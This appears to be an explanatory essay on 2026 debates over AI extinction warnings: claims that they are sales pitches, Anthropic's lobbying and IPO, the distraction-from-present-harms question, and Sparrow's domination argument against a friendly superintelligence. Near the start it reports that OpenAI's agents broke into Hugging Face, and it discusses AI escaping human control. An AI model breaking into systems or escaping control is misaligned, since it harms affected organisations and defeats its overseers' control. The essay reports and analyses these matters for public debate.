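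Some people who build these systems fear something much worse than a break-in. Seymour reports in Jacobin that Jacob Coxon resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, warning of a high chance that AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, backed him up, saying that Anthropic was trying to prevent this but had not yet solved the problem. He put the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. These fears are worth taking seriously because insiders may have seen tests that outsiders have not, but that also makes the fears hard for outsiders to check.

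A company that shared these fears might keep its strongest models for internal use only. The July incident shows that this would not make the models safe, because OpenAI had never planned to release the one that did most of the damage. Keeping models internal would also make companies harder to hold to account, because anyone can examine a product on sale, but outsiders need the owner's permission to study an internal model.

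## The September 2026 calls for a slowdown and the charge of self-interest

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon did not call their safety work fake but thought it was too weak to counter the pressure the companies were under, because people who see the danger carry on in the belief that a competitor will move faster if they stop. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

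Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on preventing misalignment, replied that Coxon was correct. He estimated a more than 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

AI executives joined the calls for a slowdown on Saturday 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed by lunchtime, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct that evening. Musk had signed the pause letter of March 2023, then announced an AI company of his own less than four months later. Berkowitz presents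 his support in 2026 as a shock, wrongly saying that he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

### How a warning can advertise

Critics say that when an AI company warns that its product may kill people, it is also boasting about the product's power. Serazio (2026) jokes in *AI "might kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that if AI can end civilisation, it can surely deal with someone's work emails. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. So when companies pay to reach ordinary customers, they seem to sell convenience.

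The boast probably matters more to investors, who will pay for the data centres only if they believe AI will change almost everything. Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin that a technology powerful enough to destroy everyone also looks like one that deserves a massive share of society's resources. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all*, likewise thinks apocalyptic ideas serve the industry's "abysmal hunger for investment capital".

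Seymour adds that the danger gives the companies a reason to keep building. They can argue that if conscientious people do not develop superintelligence, careless people will, so the world should back the conscientious ones. He traces this reasoning to 2015, when OpenAI's founders set out to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Six years later a group left OpenAI to found Anthropic, which presented itself as the more responsible company. Each new company meant as a safeguard therefore added another competitor. Coxon similarly told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

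The science writer Philip Ball is more concerned with who gets to be an expert. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand. When Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." In another article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached his number. The complaint is fair, because an estimate without a method is only a statement of what somebody believes.

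Ball also thinks this way of talking hides who is responsible. He says Amodei wrote about AI agents as though they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. A company that talks about its product this way can present itself as the world's protector against something it built.

Natasha Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, finds the timing of the warnings suspicious because they came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. But they also came soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Coxon cited such incidents when he explained his decision. The timing is therefore weak evidence of whether the warnings were meant to distract from that opposition or were prompted by alarm at the incidents.

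### Insincere, profitable or false

The complaint that the warnings are a sales pitch can mean any of three things:

1. The speakers do not believe what they are saying.
2. The warnings benefit the speakers.
3. The warnings are false.

Suppose a roofer tells a homeowner that her roof is about to leak. If he says this at every door on the street without looking at the roofs, he is insincere, but he gains nothing if she hires someone else. If she hires him, he profits from the warning, but the roof may still have been about to leak. Even if he lied about noticing a problem, there may be one. Insincerity doesn't imply profit, and neither implies that the roof is sound. The homeowner does have good reason to get a second opinion, preferably from someone who doesn't repair roofs.

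The critics mostly do not call the speakers insincere. Seymour at first dismissed AI risk on X as "100 percent bullshit" and "a PR game", but in his Jacobin article a week later he did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. Ball thinks both acted in good faith, and Lennard thinks speculating about it is a waste of time. Coxon also gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because employees own none until they have stayed for six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. He still owns a stake in OpenAI, which might rise in value if people believe in all-powerful AI, but promoting that belief would be a roundabout way to make money.

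Hubinger's case is less clear because he still works for Anthropic. Seymour describes Hubinger's statement as officially sanctioned, while Stanciuc calls it unprompted. But an approved statement can still be sincere, and a marketing department seems unlikely to want to add that the company had no plan.

Sincere warnings can still make money for the people who give them. Serazio thinks the fears of Coxon and Amodei are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not". Investors may prefer founders who believe they are building the most powerful technology in history, since believers are more persuasive than cynics. Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) treats hype as a structural part of an economy that venture capital dominates. On that account, nobody has to plan the exaggeration, because investors reward it and the companies that exaggerate grow. This is a better version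 of the charge than the claim that executives are lying, and it resembles what William Clare Roberts says about capitalists who must compete or be replaced.

### Criti-hype

Many of these critics use the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in 2021 and defined as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was thinking mainly of outsiders, such as academics and journalists, who accept a company's boasts and then object to the consequences. Suppose a firm claims its software can read a job applicant's character from her face. A critic who warns that employers will soon know everyone's character has accepted the firm's claim and helped publicize it. The critic would do better to ask whether the software works, since it may be rejecting people more or less at random. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*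 admitted that the publication's own technology section was "often fond of" criti-hype.

By 2026 people were using the word mostly for insiders. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defines it as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech", which adds a purpose that Vinsel's definition lacks. A journalist who repeats a press release in horror may only be careless, but an executive who frightens people to raise money is manipulating them. Evidence that journalists are gullible therefore doesn't show that executives are manipulative.

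In both senses, "criti-hype" applies only to criticism that exaggerates what the technology can do. Calling Coxon's warning criti-hype therefore assumes that AI will not become as dangerous as he fears, and that assumption needs separate support. Some critics offer it. Seymour argues that language models have no goals of their own, and Jones says there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human help. Jones overstates the case, since the better model in Epoch AI's test had some success, though nowhere near enough to replace researchers. Still, both arguments are about what machines can do, and the disagreement over extinction has to be settled on that question.

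### Phillips's reply from the left

Jacobin published an answer to Seymour the next day, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026). Phillips understands why people on the left are suspicious. Silicon Valley promised a great deal from cryptocurrency and Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, and earlier fears of catastrophe, such as black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, proved unfounded. But Phillips argues that, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf, a real danger can still follow false alarms, and that people will be slower to respond to it because of them. Phillips therefore wants people to examine the evidence each time.

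He lists the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the date changed to 2000, among the predicted disasters that never happened. Programmers had spent years repairing the software by then, so little went wrong partly because people had been alarmed enough to act.

Phillips also points out that many people who want stronger precautions are independent academics, regulators and whistleblowers. He names Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. These people and institutions don't sell AI, so it is hard to explain the whole worry as an industry product. But their warnings support a narrower conclusion than Coxon's. Bailey warned of a systemic risk to banking infrastructure. A failure there would be very serious, but people would survive to repair it. Phillips seems to recognise this, because he says that one can doubt AI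 will cause extinction and still think it far more dangerous than the sceptics allow.

He does not defend the companies. The version in Jacobin has a caption about how labour power and state regulation can form a "pincer movement" against AI's dangers without dismissing them as hype. A trade unionist could accept that programme without deciding whether the chance of extinction is one per cent or ten per cent.

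### The lobbying

Motives are hard to observe, but people can check what the charge of self-interest implies. If the warnings are meant to serve the companies, their lobbyists should ask for rules that cost them little. The companies should also carry on building much as before and find it easier to sell shares.

Anthropic's lobbying is the best evidence for the charge. On 16 October, nearly five weeks after Amodei's essay, Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker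 than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

This is an odd bill from a company whose head of alignment science says the company has no plan for superintelligence. His admission is a reason to make developers prove that a model is safe, but the draft would have made the government prove that it was dangerous. Once a danger is imminent, it may be too late for a court case. In July, OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the break-in until a week after it had ended.

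The draft fits some versions of the charge better than others. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, suspected a bid for "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it. People who worry about capture usually expect large companies to ask for licences and costly audits that small rivals cannot afford. Anthropic's draft was too light to fit that pattern. It looks more like an attempt to make it harder for the government to stop a model. Critics need to say in advance whether they expect strict rules or lenient ones, because if both count as proof of self-interest, no bill could count as evidence against the charge.

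Another, more innocent explanation is that Anthropic thought Congress would pass nothing stronger. In November, the company's chief executive returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he proposed principles for AI legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. He wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". Much of the argument about the draft is over whether developers should be required to hold models back.

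### The share offerings

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that the company was also winning the race he wanted to slow. It went public on 19 November, offering 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in all, in the largest IPO on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). The price rose 17 per cent on the first day, which valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion.

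Talk of extinction clearly did not scare these investors away. It is unclear whether it attracted them, since there was no otherwise identical company that sold shares in the same week without giving such warnings. Anthropic also had other attractions, including two profitable quarters in a row. AI shares fell during the September alarm, as Lennard acknowledges, so the warnings may have hurt the industry in the short run.

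OpenAI behaved less like a company using fear to raise money. In an interview released on the day he endorsed Amodei's call, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. This disappointed people who had hoped for an enormous flotation. A sceptic can reply that OpenAI was behind Anthropic at the time and may have had other reasons to wait. Still, a prediction that both companies would turn the alarm into a share sale would have been right only about Anthropic.

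### Conduct and the antitrust suit

On the evening of 12 September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, everyone would know what the warnings were for. OpenAI had already met part of this challenge, since its largest planned training run was on hold in late August.

The September promises are vague, which makes it harder to hold anyone to them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, told readers that "progress will still seem fast". He also wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over authoritarian rivals, chiefly China. Berkowitz wondered whether the four companies even agreed on what "slow" meant. A company could release a stronger model every few months and say it had kept its word. This vagueness is convenient for the companies, but it also means a run of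 new models would not prove bad faith.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026).

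The suit draws attention to a commercial motive besides advertising, which is that companies can save money by slowing down together. If every carmaker agreed to improve its engines more slowly, they would all spend less on research, and no customer could respond by buying a better car elsewhere. AI companies spend far more on competing with each other than carmakers do on engines, so an agreement to slow down could save them a great deal even if no one believed in the danger. On the other hand, companies seeking good publicity would not want a lawsuit, and companies that collude do not usually announce it on X. The subscribers have so far alleged an agreement but not proved one.

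Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver of antitrust law so that companies could talk about safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. People who sincerely fear loss of control want rivals to hold back together, but a cartel would want the same thing. Outsiders cannot easily distinguish sincere concern from collusion while the companies set the terms themselves. If a legislature set the pace instead, the companies would have no terms to agree on in private, and their sincerity would matter much less.

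### Taking the companies at their word

Karpf reaches a similar conclusion without accusing Amodei of pretending. He agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and he wants readers to take Amodei "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why ruthless private companies should have such power over the human future, whether or not AI will cause extinction. In Pettit's terms, a company that could kill everyone by mistake has an extreme form of power over them, and its good intentions do not protect them.

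The domination view therefore doesn't need the warnings to be false. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* goes further and argues that "hype" is the wrong criticism. Calling something hype makes a technical claim about what works, but AI is also a series of political projects. If all the hype vanished, nearly all the problems would remain, including the Kenyan labellers' low pay.

A legislature that took control of the pace would still have to decide how much to slow down and which systems to stop. If it believed the danger was only a sales pitch, it would have no reason to delay a powerful model that treated workers and customers fairly. It would have to judge whether such a model could escape control, and neither Coxon's lost shares nor Anthropic's successful flotation would be evidence either way.

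## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Emily Bender in 2023 and Natasha Lennard in 2026 complained that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI is doing now. That could be true even if every warning were sincere and accurate, because people have limited attention. Researchers can test this claim fairly directly, unlike a charge of bad motives.

The answer may depend on whose attention we mean. Talk of extinction could, for example, crowd present harms out of newspaper readers' worries but not out of campaigners' slogans, scientists' research topics, foundations' grants or governments' instructions to their agencies.

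It is also harder to show that talk of extinction changed how much attention present harms receive than to show that the attention changed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise and suggests that the arrival of ChatGPT explains a good deal. ChatGPT brought money and interest to AI, and fears about extinction may have followed. If so, those fears could have grown while attention to present harms fell or rose, without causing either change.

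### Five headlines about catastrophe

The best evidence about readers comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The two political scientists, based in Zurich, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The first had 3,000 American participants in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June.

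One group in each experiment read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

Participants then rated different kinds of harm. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked only whether AI would cause each harm or be capable of causing it. They came to think this question mixed up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the answers.

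| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
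| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment allows for the 69 hypotheses the researchers tested across the three studies, and by convention a P value below 0.05 counts as significant. The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, although the effect was weaker when the third study repeated the question on a ten-point scale. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. Five of the six changes in those ratings were increases, including the only significant one.

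The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Someone who believes that talk of extinction distracts from present harms could reasonably cite it. But the third study was larger, had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, and found a slight rise. The range of effects compatible with that result, calculated from its unadjusted P value of 0.45, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small loss of concern is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

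Participants in all four groups of the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than of causing an existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so. Surprisingly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though an existential catastrophe would kill everyone.

The experiments measured opinions immediately after a few minutes of reading, not after months of coverage. The control group had also lived through 2023, so its members had probably already heard that AI might end the world. In the University of Zurich's article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes is more cautious than the title, saying only that talking about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less watchful about current ones.

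### Worries and budgets

A reader can become more worried about extinction without worrying less about anything else, but budgets are limited. Suppose a foundation has $10 million a year for work on AI, and a programme officer moves $3 million of it to research on loss of control. That leaves $7 million for data labellers and everyone else, even if she cares about them as much as ever. An editor choosing the front page and a minister with room for one bill face the same problem.

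Only a few people make these decisions, and they hear from lobbyists, experts and rivals as well as from the news, so a survey of the public could miss a change in their priorities. But budgets can grow, and if alarm about extinction persuades the foundation to spend $20 million on AI, the labellers might get more than before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

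### Which messages make people act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, to find out which would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

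Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons did modestly. People tended to reject the messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk, with existential risk scoring lowest. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, and it came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, the group most receptive to it. Much of the poor result for mental health came from one badly received message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

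Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand rules on AI, and they accept that AI could cause human extinction. This makes their finding more credible, because it counts against a message that many of their allies have been using. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked around the statement of May 2023 but stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when press reports about teenagers who had killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots drew the attention that open letters had not.

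If talk of extinction moves so few people, it can hardly be monopolising public attention. It could still be a waste, since a charity that spends its budget on an ineffective message has no money left for a better one. The test did not measure this, or whether a message about extinction makes a message about jobs less effective. It compared messages with each other and did not record what people later did. In the team's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility, and they seldom saw a reason for political action.

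The low score for inequality fits poorly with the domination view. Parents worried about chatbots and clerks worried about being replaced may both have a complaint about corporate power, but people did not respond much to messages that stated that complaint in general terms. People aged 25 to 34 were the exception, and responded most strongly to inequality.

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns on familiar harms will also help against unfamiliar ones. A law that parents demand after a suicide might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would be useful against a system escaping control. They admit that such a campaign might win only an age limit on chatbots. Attention to a present harm would then have displaced work on extinction, the reverse of what the distraction argument claims.

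### Two fields that seldom write together

Some fear that AI safety research draws talented people and good jobs away from AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, used a language model to discard irrelevant ones, and kept 6,442. Of these, 2,874 used only safety keywords, 2,959 used only ethics keywords and 609 used both.

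Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among researchers with more than one paper. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one category. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher could be linked within five co-authorship steps in 16.9 per cent of pairs, less often than the 21.5 per cent found when the labels in the same network were shuffled at random.

The separation is real, but some of the paper's language about it is too strong. It calls contact between the two fields extremely fragile because the best-connected 1 per cent of authors sit on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains between the fields. When the labels were shuffled, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of the concentration seems to come from a few prolific people connecting everyone else, and little from hostility between safety and ethics. In addition, 51 per cent of the authors on the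 map counted as mixed because they had used at least one keyword from each field's list.

AI ethics and AI safety can be separate fields without one drawing attention from the other, just as dentists and vets rarely write papers together but don't shrink each other's professions. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction argument itself helps to explain why the two fields keep apart. They did not trace whether anyone left ethics for safety, or whether a university closed a post in one field to open one in the other.

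*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* compares what the two fields study, using 1,770 ethics papers from the two main ethics conferences since 2018 and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and a number of individual researchers. The totals are nearly equal because of how the researchers gathered the papers, so they don't show which field is ahead. The researchers used software to look for patterns in the titles and abstracts, and then one of the two read them and assigned each paper up to three categories of risk and of remedy.

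Only the ethics papers gave much coverage to management by algorithm, which was the warehouse workers' complaint, or to people with no way to challenge an automated decision, which was the Dutch parents'. Safety papers were almost alone in covering topics such as agents that collude with each other and outsiders who tamper with an agent's reward signal. But both fields studied at least seven of the same kinds of risk, including systems nobody can interpret, misleading benchmarks, weak governance and malicious use. Both also worked on how to teach machines what people value.

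The study's most relevant finding for distraction is that the abstracts of the two fields have become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers have moved towards the typical ethics paper. If fear of extinction were shifting the focus of the whole subject, one would expect ethics papers to have moved towards safety papers instead. The evidence is weak, since papers with similar wording can have different aims, and the researchers warn that scientists may simply be using the same AI tools to polish their prose.

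They also describe four ways in which people handle the divide:

1. In radical confrontation, each side tries to discredit the other. This can expose hidden assumptions, but it easily turns into personal attacks that put newcomers off.
2. Disengagement means declining to discuss the tension at all, often in the name of sticking to technical work.
3. Under compartmentalised coexistence, the two sides share conferences and committees but talk past each other.
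4. Critical bridging involves saying plainly where the sides disagree and working together on problems they share.

The researchers favour the fourth. Coexistence can leave a problem that neither field addresses. The secrecy agreements in Nairobi, for example, matter to both fields, but under a strict division of labour each might leave them to the other. The researchers leave out funding, though they acknowledge that money and lobbying may be the main causes of the confrontation.

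### What 272 experts ranked highest

Experts are few, but their priorities matter because they advise the people who set budgets. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists about 24 risks in a Delphi study, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

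For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Power centralisation, in which AI concentrates power and resources in few hands, came fourth in average severity with 3.47 out of 5. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks all scored 3.49, so the order among the four means very little. When all the experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, power centralisation came second with 23.5 per cent, behind weapons and cyberattacks with 26.8 per cent.

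The category closest to "loss of control" was AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which was not among the five most severe. The experts gave it roughly a 17 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and 9 per cent if they took pragmatic, affordable precautions. The figures for power centralisation were 18 and 11 per cent. However, the dangerous capabilities category, at 21.5 and 12 per cent, also covered harm from misaligned systems, so concern about losing control is split across at least two categories.

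The risk of inequality and unemployment also missed the top five for severity, but at 11 per cent it was one of only five risks that stayed above 10 per cent even with precautions. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines this risk to include "exploitative dependencies between workers and employers", which is close to what a labour republican would call domination. One expert thought power centralisation was especially hard to address because the companies building AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

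These percentages are not chances of extinction, because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out that the percentages can't be added up either, since the categories overlap. Each risk also had a different panel, with 125 people with expertise in misaligned goals, 80 in power centralisation and 66 in inequality, and specialists may be inclined to think their own subject grave.

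Still, by late 2025 these experts had heard two and a half years of loud warnings about extinction, and they ranked the concentration of power at least as high as misaligned goals. If the warnings had pushed concentration of power out of expert discussion, the experts would probably have ranked it lower. A single survey can't show whether they would have ranked it even higher without the warnings.

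### The British institute that changed its name

The best evidence for the distraction claim comes from governments. When Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects connected to extreme dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers said they did not mean to belittle these concerns, but thought existing international processes and national governments could handle them better. That division of work is sensible if those other bodies do their part, but the summit's limited time still went mainly to extreme risks.

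The British government set up its AI Safety Institute at the same time. Its founding plans included testing models for biased output and discrimination as well as for loss of control. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and the government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. It would also form a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

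So attention did move away from one present harm, but much of it went to others, such as fraud and the sexual abuse of children. A House of Lords committee had already warned policymakers not to let existential fears distract them from immediate issues. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the near-term risks the committee named were cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation. The institute's new remit overlaps a good deal with that list. "Present harms" can evidently mean crimes that frighten a government as well as injustices it commits, and a minister may be more comfortable studying the crimes.

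The timing suggests that pressures other than talk of extinction led to the change. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had said he was there to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the closing declaration. The British government also wanted AI companies to invest. A government driven by fear of extinction would have had little reason to drop the word "safety", since people with that fear use it to name their field.

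A critic can answer that the institute dropped bias and kept the extreme risks when it had to narrow its work. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million project on alignment. On this view, talk of extinction had helped to create a body that ranked risks by how many people they could kill, and a biased welfare model will always come near the bottom of that ranking. This is plausible, though nobody has produced a document showing that officials reasoned this way. Britain's equality and data protection regulators also remained responsible for bias, so the institute's decision did not necessarily leave the country less protected against it.

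In US federal policy, extinction risk and present harms gained and lost support together, and neither gained at the other's expense. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, addressed bias, fraud, privacy and job losses alongside extreme risks. President Trump, whose administration wanted fewer rules for AI companies, revoked the order on his first day back in office. His administration later removed "safety" from the name of the US AI Safety Institute.

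### Where the grants went

Few figures on philanthropy are available, and most are early. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years (about $114,000 a year). In August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three years (about $443,000 a year). Its support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year between the same two dates. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work centred on AI's present harms.

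So the summer of extinction headlines did not stop the best-known critics of those headlines from getting funding. The headlines may even have helped them, if funders wanted to strengthen the other side of the argument or had become more interested in AI. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and some of these decisions may have begun before the headlines. We also can't infer much from a few famous recipients about small groups, such as a union of content moderators, that might have applied and failed.

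Measuring crowding out requires knowing where the money for AI safety would otherwise have gone. Much of it comes from donors in the effective altruism movement, who might have spent it on malaria nets or pandemic preparation rather than algorithmic bias. Safety research could then be taking money from malaria patients but not from the labellers. Public money raises the same difficulty, because £15 million for alignment could otherwise have funded a fairness programme or a different security project, or slightly reduced the deficit.

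### Where the claim stands

The distraction claim does best where time or staff are fixed, and worst where people are free to worry about several things at once.

| Level | Verdict on the distraction claim |
|---|---|
| Individual readers | Contradicted for brief exposure, untested for years of coverage |
| Campaigning | Untested, though extinction is too weak a theme to dominate the public's attention |
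| Research | Untested as to people and posts, with slight evidence against it in what safety papers discuss |
| Expert priorities | Some evidence against it, from a single survey |
| News editors | Untested |
| Governments | Supported for the agenda of the 2023 summit, unproven as the cause of the institute's change in 2025 |
| Funding | Contradicted for a few prominent groups, untested for the total |

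A large foundation could settle more than another survey of readers would if it published its AI grants by subject since 2021, along with the applications it rejected and the reasons it gave at the time. If groups working on welfare algorithms or labellers' pay lost out to projects on loss of control after May 2023, and the foundation's notes gave the risk of extinction as the reason, that would prove the critics right.

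## A kind superintelligence that could still do as it liked

In 2023 the philosopher Robert Sparrow described a future in which domination and loss of control, which donors and campaigners often treat as rival causes, would be much the same thing. In this future, engineers build a superintelligence that turns out to be friendly. It looks after people, never harms them and perhaps cures their diseases, but it could do anything it liked with them and nobody could stop it.

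In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if we were lucky, the machines might decide to keep us as pets. Some people like the idea. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, as wanting to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". Sparrow thinks this would be a disaster however comfortable it was, because a pet has the run of the house only while its owner allows it. He relies on Pettit's definition of domination as a capacity to interfere at will, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

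1. People are free only if no one can interfere in their choices at will, even someone who never does.
2. A superintelligence could interfere in almost any human choice.
3. It would be clever enough to defeat any attempt to stop it.
4. Friendliness would affect what it wanted to do, but not what it could do.
5. So people who lived alongside even a friendly superintelligence would be unfree.
6. People should want to be free, so they should not want anyone to build one.

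Whether Luck is right matters because many safety researchers hope for a friendly machine. He compares the decision to build one to boarding a plane. Passengers accept a small chance of a crash because they expect to arrive safely. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay home whatever the odds of a crash, at least if home was safe.

### Would good intentions help?

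One objection is that a friendly machine would interfere only for our good. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. For Pettit, interference leaves people free only if they can effectively contest it. Sparrow also considers a machine that asks people what they want and does it, like a very good civil service. That machine could still choose to stop listening. Citizens can, as a last resort, overthrow a government that stops listening, but they could not overthrow a superintelligence. Amsterdam's welfare recipients were in a much milder version of this position when the city consulted them about Smart Check and then went ahead over their objections.

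The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that engineers might make the machine unable to want to harm us. Sparrow argues that a machine that merely never will want to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it did want to. A machine that cannot want to might leave them free, but he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on something so much cleverer than its makers. He also suspects that a mind with fixed desires would not be an agent, and so not truly intelligent. And if the engineers got human interests slightly wrong, the machine would be stuck with their mistake.

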